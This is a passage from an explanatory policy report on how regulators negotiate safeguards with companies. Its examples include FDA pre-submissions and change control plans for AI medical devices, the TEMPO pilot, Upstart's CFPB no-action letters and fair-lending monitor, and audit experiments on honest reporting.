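The company then runs its tests and applies to market the device. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification.

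### Why the advice doesn't bind

A company can ignore the FDA's advice, although its application should then explain why. The FDA can also refuse an application from a company that followed every suggestion. At the pre-submission stage, the FDA reviews the plan for a study, and even a well-designed study may show that the device doesn't work.

The FDA intends to stand by its advice if the later application matches what the company described. According to the guidance, the agency will change its position only for important new issues that bear on its decision, such as a newly discovered risk. This gives companies some certainty, but it could also preserve mistakes. If FDA staff overlooked a known problem, the problem isn't new, and a reviewer who wants to raise it later has to justify the change to managers.

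The company also chooses the questions. FDA staff generally concentrate on those and may not review anything else in the file. The guidance warns that a lack of comment from staff on another topic doesn't mean the evidence on it is good enough. A company that knows about a weakness can therefore ask about something else, leaving FDA staff to find the weakness during the marketing review.

### When would advice make a device safer?

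FDA advice can improve a study without making the approved device safer. Suppose a company plans to test software for detecting skin cancer almost entirely on light-skinned patients, and the FDA tells it to include more people with dark skin. If reviewers would have rejected the original study, the advice helps the company avoid a failed application, and patients may get a useful device sooner. The advice prevents errors only if reviewers would have accepted the original study.

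In an invented example, 10 out of 100 planned devices have a serious flaw, and the marketing review catches 8 of them. Early advice leads companies to fix 5 of the 10 before the review. If those 5 are a typical mix, the review would have caught 4 of them anyway, so the number of flawed devices that reach patients falls from 2 to 1. If the review would have caught all 5, the number stays at 2. The second outcome is quite plausible, because the people who give the advice know what reviewers look for.

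Early negotiation can improve safety more where the review demands little. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people, and that many AI devices enter the market with limited or no clinical evaluation. In a pre-submission, the FDA could encourage a company to run a clinical study that it would otherwise skip. But the agency must also follow "least burdensome" principles, under which it asks for no more evidence than it needs, so a cautious company might learn that it can collect less evidence than it had planned.

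The FDA's guidance states that early interaction "may improve the quality of subsequent submissions" and shorten reviews. The agency's performance targets don't test this prediction. The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft agreement with the device industry, includes two targets that the agency could meet without making any device safer: answering 90 percent of pre-submissions within 70 days, for up to 5,000 a year, and cutting the average time to a 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112 over five years.

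Simply comparing devices with and without a pre-submission wouldn't show whether early negotiation makes devices safer, because selection effects could bias the result in either direction. Companies with unusual devices have more reason to ask for advice, and their devices may be riskier and take longer to review. Careful companies may also ask more often, and their devices may be safer whatever the FDA tells them.

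The 5,000 limit could allow a fairer test. Once the FDA has accepted that many requests in a year, it will answer most others only as resources permit. If demand exceeds the limit, companies that file just before and just after it is reached should be fairly similar but receive advice at different speeds. The FDA could then compare the quality of their evidence and their later recalls. This would measure the effect of getting advice faster, rather than the effect of getting it at all, and some companies might time their requests to file before the limit is reached. The agency would also need complete records, because it currently links a pre-submission to the later application only if the company mentions it in the cover letter.

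### A plan for future changes

Some negotiations with the FDA produce terms that still apply after the device goes on sale. In a predetermined change control plan, a company lists changes it expects to make to its device and explains how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without the new application that significant changes would otherwise require. Congress put these plans into law in 2022. They suit AI well because developers often want to retrain a system on new data.

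For example, a company might sell software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as each version still detects at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the software on children would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

The FDA highly recommends that companies first discuss a predetermined change control plan with it in a pre-submission. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on good practice, suggests raising questions such as whether updates may install automatically. By law, the FDA may require the plan to set performance requirements for changes and to make the company notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Because the FDA doesn't have to require these protections, plans can differ a lot in how well they protect patients.

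The details of testing matter because the FDA reviews the plan once, while the company may use it many times. Suppose a version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the company tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring fresh test data.

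Another weak plan would compare each version only with the one before. If each update may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates can lower accuracy by ten points. A fixed minimum, like the 92 percent in the example, prevents this.

Without a plan, putting every change through the full process might have caught more bad updates, but it might also have led the company to leave an outdated version in use for years.

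### Terms that bind later companies

When the FDA grants a company's request for De Novo classification of a moderate-risk device, it sets requirements, called special controls, for all devices of that type. These can include particular tests, clinical data or warnings on the label. Other companies can then use the faster 510(k) route by comparing their devices with the first one, but they have to meet the same controls.

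In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The special controls set by that decision require clinical performance data and a training program for the people who take the photographs. A competitor with similar software has to provide these too, even though it took no part in the original talks with the FDA.

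Companies that copy a product tested in the FCA's sandbox may not have to follow the limits set for that test. Under De Novo, later companies that get permission to sell similar devices must also follow the safeguards. The FDA also publishes the controls, so outsiders can criticize them.

The FDA has to write the controls based on only one device. If it misses a danger, the controls may leave that danger unaddressed in every later device of that type. The first company may also favor requirements that it already meets and that would be expensive for its rivals, whether or not those requirements protect patients.

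Being the first company to seek authorization for a new type of device also has drawbacks. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that most companies are staying with uses that don't trigger device rules, and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The FDA can't negotiate safeguards for products outside its authority.

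### Certifying the company instead of the device

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA tested a more ambitious idea with nine companies. Under software precertification, it would have certified companies and their internal processes rather than individual products (pharmaphorum, *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*, 2022). According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022), the FDA would first appraise the company, then decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale. Any such review would be shorter than usual, and the FDA would check the product's performance in real use.

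Precertification was appealing because software changes quickly, and a company with good methods should usually notice and fix its own mistakes. But a careful company can still release a dangerous product, especially in a field where it has little experience. The program would have relied heavily on real-world monitoring to catch such products.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and conceded that it lacked the legal authority to create the program it had envisioned, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Device law generally requires the agency to make a decision about each product, even if the company has a good record. Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed* reports that the agency concluded a new framework would need legislation. EPA had run into a similar obstacle with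 Project XL.

### TEMPO trades enforcement for data

The FDA's newest pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), covers digital devices for common chronic conditions. It needs no new legislation because the FDA promises not to enforce existing law. A participant can offer its device without first getting the FDA's authorization for that use, but only within ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that began in July 2026 and rewards providers for improving patients' health.

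The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* describes what the agency may ask for in return. A company should submit evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan to reduce risks, and goals for patient outcomes. It should also propose interim reports on adverse events and new risks, which the FDA suggests submitting at intervals "such as every 6 months". Clinicians have to supervise the treatment.

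The relief can extend to the FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics committees. The payment model still gives patients some protection, because it requires providers who use a TEMPO device to obtain enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

The FDA plans to admit up to 40 companies. By August 21, 2026, it had selected the four that Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists:

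| Company | Product | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI-driven guidance | People with, or being screened for, prediabetes or type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence Solutions | Tool that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
| Limbic | AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |
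| SonderMind | App for use alongside therapy or medication | Adults with moderate depression or anxiety |

Cadence and Limbic use generative AI, so TEMPO gives patients access to a kind of device that the FDA has never authorized. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses.

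TEMPO is supposed to exclude devices with the potential for serious risk, but it is hard to see how all four products meet that condition. A wrong change to blood pressure medication can cause a fall or a stroke, and a voice agent may talk to a patient who becomes suicidal. Supervision and excluding some patients should reduce these dangers. MedTech Dive reports, for instance, that SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidality, manic episodes or psychosis. However, somebody has to notice when a patient's condition changes during treatment.

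The data may also be less informative than they sound, because the FDA asks for performance goals but doesn't mention a comparison group. Suppose 40 percent of patients with depression would improve within three months without an app. An app that does nothing would then meet a goal of 40 percent. Patients often seek help when they feel worst, so some improvement is likely whatever the treatment. Comparing TEMPO patients with similar ACCESS patients who don't use the device would show much more clearly whether the device helps.

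The FDA expects participants to discuss a timetable for marketing authorization and eventually apply, but it sets no common deadline. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the data as useful for authorization when Limbic "decides to seek it", and says the company could reach 34 million Medicare patients. A company with access to that many patients has less reason to apply quickly. Its main incentive to apply is that the permission doesn't cover sales outside ACCESS, which matters most to companies that want to expand beyond Medicare.

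### What recalls show

Recalls provide some evidence of how well device review works in general. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8 percent. Half of those recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorization. This suggests that reviewers missed some problems that soon appeared in ordinary use, although many AI devices are so new that any later recalls haven't happened yet.

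Of the 43 recalled devices, 13 had reported a clinical performance study. Whether devices without a study were recalled more often depends on how many of all 903 devices had one. If half did, the recall rate was about 3 percent for devices with a study and 7 percent for those without. If only 30 percent did, the two rates were about the same.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This supports asking companies for more clinical evidence, but it doesn't prove that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls. Companies that publish little about their testing may also be less careful in other ways.

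Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. The same study found that few AI devices had formally left the market, and a company may recall a device to fix a fault before it hurts anyone. A company that never looks for faults may have no recalls.

None of these figures show whether pre-submissions work. The FDA keeps the existence of pre-submissions confidential where the law allows, so outside researchers can't easily compare companies that sought advice with those that didn't.

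### Promises to collect evidence later

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to MedTech Dive, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. The agency also suggested that developers of the underlying AI models could give it confidential information about those models, since a device company that builds on someone else's model may not know how it works.

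More monitoring after launch could reveal rare harms that no affordable study would find beforehand. But companies have less reason to cooperate once they are selling the device. A late study delays a company's revenue before authorization, but costs it little afterwards unless the FDA is willing to take away a product that patients already rely on. The same problem affects the post-approval studies that the FDA can require when it approves a high-risk device.

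Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

The FDA would have more bargaining power if a device's authorization expired unless the company delivered the promised evidence. The company would then lose money if a study ran late, just as it does before authorization. Utah's agreements create a similar incentive because they lapse after 12 months unless the state extends them.

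## What happens after a regulator promises not to enforce a rule?

A promise not to enforce a rule usually depends on a description of the product at the time of the promise. Utah's agreement with Doctronic and the FDA's TEMPO pilot both include such promises, but neither has run long enough to show what happens when a product changes a lot. An older and better-documented case is the lending company Upstart, whose machine-learning model kept changing while the company held two no-action letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that enforces consumer finance law.

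### Whom the promise binds

A no-action letter leaves open whether the activity is legal. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, have answered companies' requests for these letters for decades. They usually write that they would not recommend enforcement to the commissioners, who remain free to disagree. The SEC publishes the letters, and other companies in the same position often rely on them. A safeguard in one letter can therefore spread through an industry without a new rule, but the SEC doesn't check in advance that each company relying on the letter is in the same position.

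The CFPB's no-action letters were narrower. Under a policy adopted in 2016, the bureau planned to issue them only in exceptional cases, according to Venable's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017). In the first letter, staff wrote that they had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending (CFPB, 2017). The letter covered one model, as Upstart had described it, and applied to no other company. It didn't bind the courts, other agencies or the bureau itself.

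Staff could withdraw the letter at any time, for any reason, including a change to the product, though they planned to warn Upstart first and let it respond. The letter would also stop applying automatically if Upstart had misdescribed important facts or broken its commitments, and staff could then recommend action over past conduct. This gave Upstart a good reason to be truthful, as long as the bureau could find out if it wasn't.

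| | Typical SEC staff letter | Upstart's 2017 letter | Upstart's 2020 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Staff | Staff | The bureau |
| What it covers | Rules named in the request | Lending discrimination | Lending discrimination and unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| How long it lasts | Usually no end date | Three years | Three years |
| Who uses it | The company and often others like it | Upstart | Upstart |
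| Regular reports | Usually none | Quarterly | More extensive than before |

Many SEC letters concern a single transaction or a fixed arrangement, so the facts seldom change afterwards. A lender that keeps retraining its model is a much harder case, because each retraining can change the facts.

### What Upstart gave in return

Upstart's platform helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Its model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early, using their education and work history as well as ordinary credit data. This created a legal risk because the rules then in force prohibited disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A lender could break the law by using a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, if the practice served no legitimate business need or could be replaced by a less discriminatory alternative. In its application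 for the second letter, Upstart (2020) complained that regulators had never said which test results would suggest a violation by an AI model.

In return for the 2017 letter, Upstart agreed to a confidential plan for testing the model and managing its risks. It sent the bureau information about the model every quarter. It also had to notify the bureau before considering new variables, according to a post on LexBlog.

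Upstart was already using its model when it applied for the letter, and had arranged more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion, according to Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored its lending. Without the letter, Upstart would most plausibly have kept using the same model without reporting to the bureau. If so, the bureau gained information and gave up little, unless it would otherwise have taken enforcement action.

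### More loans, but the same gaps

The bureau published some results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one, which used only ordinary credit and application data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. Applicants with fairly weak credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to be approved.

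The bureau didn't replicate the analysis, so these are the company's own figures. They also depend on how well Upstart's hypothetical model represents what other lenders would have done. In its 2020 application, Upstart reported a larger advantage for 2019, with 44 percent more approvals and rates 4.79 percentage points lower.

Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, but this is weak evidence that the gaps between groups narrowed. For example, if a traditional model approved 40 percent of white applicants and 34 percent of Black applicants, and both rates rose by 27 percent, they would reach about 51 and 43 percent. Black applicants would still be 85 percent as likely as white applicants to get a loan, and the gap would have grown from 6 percentage points to almost 8.

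The bureau also reported that Upstart's tests had found no disparities requiring further analysis under the plan. But those tests measured whether Upstart's model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. Relman Colfax later warned against using traditional models as a benchmark for fairness, since they can produce large disparities themselves. A company could therefore pass such a test despite large disparities, as long as they were no larger than the traditional model's.

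### Why Upstart gave up the letter

The second letter, issued on November 30, 2020, gave Upstart broader protection. In exchange, Upstart agreed to report more and run additional tests for discrimination (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart*, 2020). The company also had to tell the bureau about significant changes to its model before making them.

Such changes were bound to come up. Upstart had already released nine major versions in six years, and at that pace a three-year letter would have to cover four or five more.

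On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The bureau wanted more time to review them. Upstart then asked the bureau to end the letter immediately, and the bureau ended it on June 8, about 18 months early.

Upstart and the bureau agreed that speed conflicted with careful review. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022) reports that Upstart told the bureau it needed to respond quickly to volatile credit markets. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the bureau accepted that a proper review would prevent quick decisions about the model. It wanted a more rigorous review partly because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement. After almost five years of letters, the bureau stated that it had not done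 the analysis needed to decide whether the model broke the law.

The model change was probably not Upstart's only reason for asking to leave. In its announcement, the company also mentioned the bureau's changing priorities. In May 2022 the bureau had said it would put less emphasis on deals with individual companies, which made the letter less valuable. Upstart had given notice of the new variables before then but asked to leave afterwards. The planned change seems to have started the dispute, and the bureau's declining interest made leaving easier.

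The letter required Upstart only to give notice of changes, but the bureau could withdraw it if it disliked a change, so in practice Upstart needed something close to approval. Such an arrangement is hard to sustain when delay is expensive, because the company can avoid the review by giving up the letter. The law still applied to Upstart after the letter ended, but the bureau lost its right to advance notice just as the company was making a large change. By then the model affected far more people, since Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans in 2021, including car loans outside the letter's scope.

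If Upstart and the regulator had agreed in advance which changes the company could make and which tests those changes had to pass, they might have avoided the choice between a slow review and no review. The FDA's change control plans work this way.

### What an independent monitor found

Private groups were also scrutinizing Upstart. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people who had attended certain minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, the day after the bureau issued its second letter, Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, signed an agreement appointing Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

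Upstart changed how it grouped colleges before the testing began. It had been using their students' average entrance exam scores as one factor. It switched to graduates' incomes, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges would rank equal to others on average.

The monitor tested for variables that worked mainly as stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence of any. However, its method couldn't test the combinations of variables that a machine-learning model forms internally, as Relman Colfax (2021) acknowledged in the second of its four public reports.

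The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked more closely if the result was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first quarters of 2021 and 2022. There were also gaps in interest rates, but none reached the monitor's threshold for concern.

These findings don't prove illegal discrimination. The monitor didn't adjust for differences in creditworthiness, and it had often seen similar gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart called the gaps an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

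The gaps are also compatible with the results the bureau published in 2019. Upstart's model could approve more people in every group than a traditional model would and still approve Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. But the monitor found the gaps while the bureau's second letter was in force, and anyone who had read only the 2019 results could easily have missed them.

### A fairer model, too late

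The monitor then searched for a version of the model that would narrow the gap without losing much accuracy. It tried many combinations of variables and settings, and described two of the resulting models in its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022):

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Narrower | Small enough to meet the 0.90 threshold |
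| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan's performance correctly, so they probably overstate the cost of switching. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative, while lenders and investors would have taken any direct losses.

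Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model. This matters for borrowers too, because approving loans they can't repay doesn't help them. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

The model changed faster than either the bureau or the monitor could review it, so the monitor recommended a procedure for testing each new version instead of recommending one particular replacement. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). These included the 0.90 threshold, better tests before each update and tighter limits on variables that could reveal an applicant's age.

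### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough. A model's measured accuracy depends partly on which borrowers happen to be in the test. The monitor wanted Upstart to accept a fairer model if its average error fell within the likely range for the existing model. Upstart compared the two models on the same borrowers and wanted to reject an alternative that was reliably less accurate, even slightly.

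In an invented example, the existing model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points on five groups of borrowers, and the fairer model is 4 points worse on each. The existing model's average could vary by chance by about 7 points either way, which is more than the 4-point difference, so the monitor would accept the fairer model. Upstart would reject it because it is worse on all five groups.

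Upstart's method is better at showing which model is more accurate, but it can't show whether a 4-point difference matters in practice. Under the monitor's rule, more test runs would have shrunk the acceptable range from about 10 points to 5, even though the cost of a less accurate model stayed the same. A limit based on lost profit or additional defaults would be easier to defend. Upstart already had a rough limit for its own updates. It generally didn't replace its model for a gain of less than 1 point, and Model 2 would still have failed by that standard.

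The monitor had some evidence that small differences shrink in real use. In a separate test, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. But the test used a simplified version of Upstart's system, and the monitor had used data from the later period to help choose the fairer model's variables.

The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that if a lender almost never accepts a fairer model, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor didn't verify.

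As a private monitor, Relman Colfax could recommend changes but not order them. In its final report in March 2024, the firm was still asking regulators to explain when a lender must adopt a less discriminatory model. Upstart had hoped its no-action letter would help clarify how the law applied to AI lending. The bureau had received almost five years of data under the letters, but other lenders still had no clear standard to follow.

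### The bureau changes its mind

The CFPB let its no-action policy and a similar sandbox policy expire on September 30, 2022. According to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), the bureau concluded that the policies had not advanced innovation that benefits consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation. Upstart's case supports the second criticism more clearly than the first. The company's testing plan was confidential, and the public learned much more from the private monitor's four reports than from the bureau's summary of Upstart's results.

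The bureau tried again in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with a policy that set up a formal application process for promises not to take supervisory or enforcement action (America's Credit Unions, *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*). On May 12, 2025, it withdrew the policy along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to Reg Report's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025), but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the policy as withdrawn in June 2026.

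The bureau changed course four times between 2016 and 2025, counting a revision in 2019. A company has less reason to accept expensive safeguards in exchange for a promise that the regulator's next director may not value. Withdrawing the policy didn't repeal any lending law, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) advises companies to expect continued federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits. But the bureau no longer has a published process for lenders to offer test results and advance notice of changes in return for legal protection.

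## Can regulators rely on what companies report to them?

Under most negotiated safeguard agreements, the regulator learns about a product's risks mainly from the company that sells it. The CFPB, for example, published Upstart's own figures without replicating them, and Doctronic employs the physicians who review its AI's prescription renewals. How far a regulator can trust such information depends on how much the company stands to lose by reporting honestly and on who checks its reports.

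### When honesty pays

In a private negotiation, a company can reveal things it would never publish, because its competitors won't see them. The regulator can also encourage honesty by reducing penalties for violations that companies report themselves. Suppose a company discovers that its product has broken a rule, and there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will find out on its own and impose a $100,000 penalty. Keeping quiet costs the company $10,000 on average. If the penalty for a self-reported violation is only $5,000, the company saves an average of $5,000 by reporting it.

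A company has less reason to report honestly when its permission to operate depends on good results. Suppose a waiver is worth $200,000 to the company, and there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator will cancel it after an honest report of a serious fault. Reporting the fault then costs the company $60,000 on average. If it hides the fault, it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, losing the waiver and paying the full $100,000 penalty, for an average cost of $30,000. Hiding the fault therefore costs less unless the chance of being caught rises above 20 percent. The regulator could encourage honesty by promising to cancel less often, but that might leave a dangerous product in use.

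Utah's pilots create this kind of pressure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance to the next stage. This is a sensible safety rule, but it also gives the company a reason to want a high agreement rate. The company also pays for a physician's time whenever the AI escalates a case, so the office's claim that a company "gains nothing by escalating less" is hard to accept.

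A company can make its results look better without lying. It can classify a serious error as minor, or avoid looking for harm in the first place.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to get honest reports comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants and then reported to the state's pollution regulator.

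Judging by the prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the regulator could ban them for filing inaccurate reports and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years:

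- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

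If each visit independently has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89 percent chance of at least one back-check.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56 percent of the repeat readings were. The gap was wider for airborne particles, with 7 percent of plants over the limit according to the auditors and 59 percent according to the colleges. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

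Under the new rules, the 29-point gap shrank to about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. After the researchers adjusted for which kinds of plants submitted audits, the improvement was 19 points instead of 23.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules had changed their incentives. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the new system.

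### Did honest reports reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants that had followed the new rules. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, the average reading for biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, was more than six times the limit. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations in that measure would equal about 1.4 times the limit.

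The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The way penalties were used probably explains this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when their pollution was reported honestly.

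The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the cost of cutting pollution, and produced benefits of about $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Companies that report themselves

Regulators can sometimes get useful information without sending in an outside auditor. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly, fix them and take steps to prevent more. Companies must also commit to checking their compliance systematically. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations this way between 1997 and 2003.

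Critics doubted that the policy uncovered much. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, found that the typical violation reported under it was fairly minor, and that these cases were more likely than EPA's ordinary cases to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. But a company that reports a minor violation may also be catching bigger problems before they cause damage.

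*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with others in the same industries that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After reporting themselves, facilities had 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, relative to the comparison group. That was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17 percent less often.

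The improvement came mainly from facilities with clean records. Their accidental releases fell by 23 percent, and their inspections fell by about as much. At facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, releases fell by 7 percent, which could be chance, and inspections didn't change noticeably. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the journal version of the study, also concluded that companies that reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

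This evidence supports a cooperative approach, but the figures for accidental releases come from a national inventory that relies on the facilities' own reports. Reported releases fell most clearly at the facilities that regulators had started to inspect less, so some of the fall could be due to weaker reporting. Companies also chose whether to come forward. A new manager who wanted to clean up a plant might have reported old violations and replaced leaking tanks even without the policy.

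It is also unclear whether regulators rewarded the right companies. In *Should you turn yourself in?*, Stafford (2007) found that hazardous waste facilities with poor records got the larger reduction in inspections. Toffel and Short found the opposite for Clean Air Act inspections. Stafford also found that facilities with frequent inspections were more likely to report themselves, which fits the earlier example of a company that confesses only if it is likely enough to get caught.

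### What regulators and the public can see

The programs differ in how much information they collect, but even more in how much of it outsiders can check:

| Program | What the regulator receives | Who checks it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Doctronic pilot | Monthly figures, complaints, a sample of cases and known adverse outcomes | Doctronic's physicians and the state, with volunteer clinicians added later | The contract and summaries of reports |
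| FCA sandbox | A test plan and a final report | An FCA case officer | General lessons, some examples and program-wide figures |
| FDA pre-submission | A study plan and questions, with results to follow in the application | FDA reviewers | Usually nothing, not even that the request exists |
| SEC staff letter | The company's description of its plans | SEC staff, usually with no later reports | The letter |
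| Upstart's no-action letters | Regular information about the model and its test results | CFPB staff | The letters and a summary of some results |

Utah is the most open of these regulators about its terms. It publishes each signed agreement, including the permitted drugs and the measures the company must report. However, the public mostly gets summaries of what companies then report.

Regulators and companies can also change what data is collected after they sign an agreement. By the time it had received two monthly reports, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had postponed some of Doctronic's data collection "by mutual agreement". It still found the reports in "substantial compliance" with the contract. Anyone who had read only the signed contract would have thought the state was collecting more data than it was.

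Applications can be harder for outsiders to see than agreements. Utah's AI statute has no confidentiality rule, so the state's general records law applies. Under the version of Utah Code's *Protected records* (2025) in force until May 2026, an agency could protect trade secrets, as well as commercial information if releasing it would cause unfair competitive injury or make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future. An AI company could seek this protection for parts of its application. Doctronic's proposal became public because the parties attached it to their contract, but a rejected proposal has no contract, so outsiders may never learn which risks the state refused to accept.

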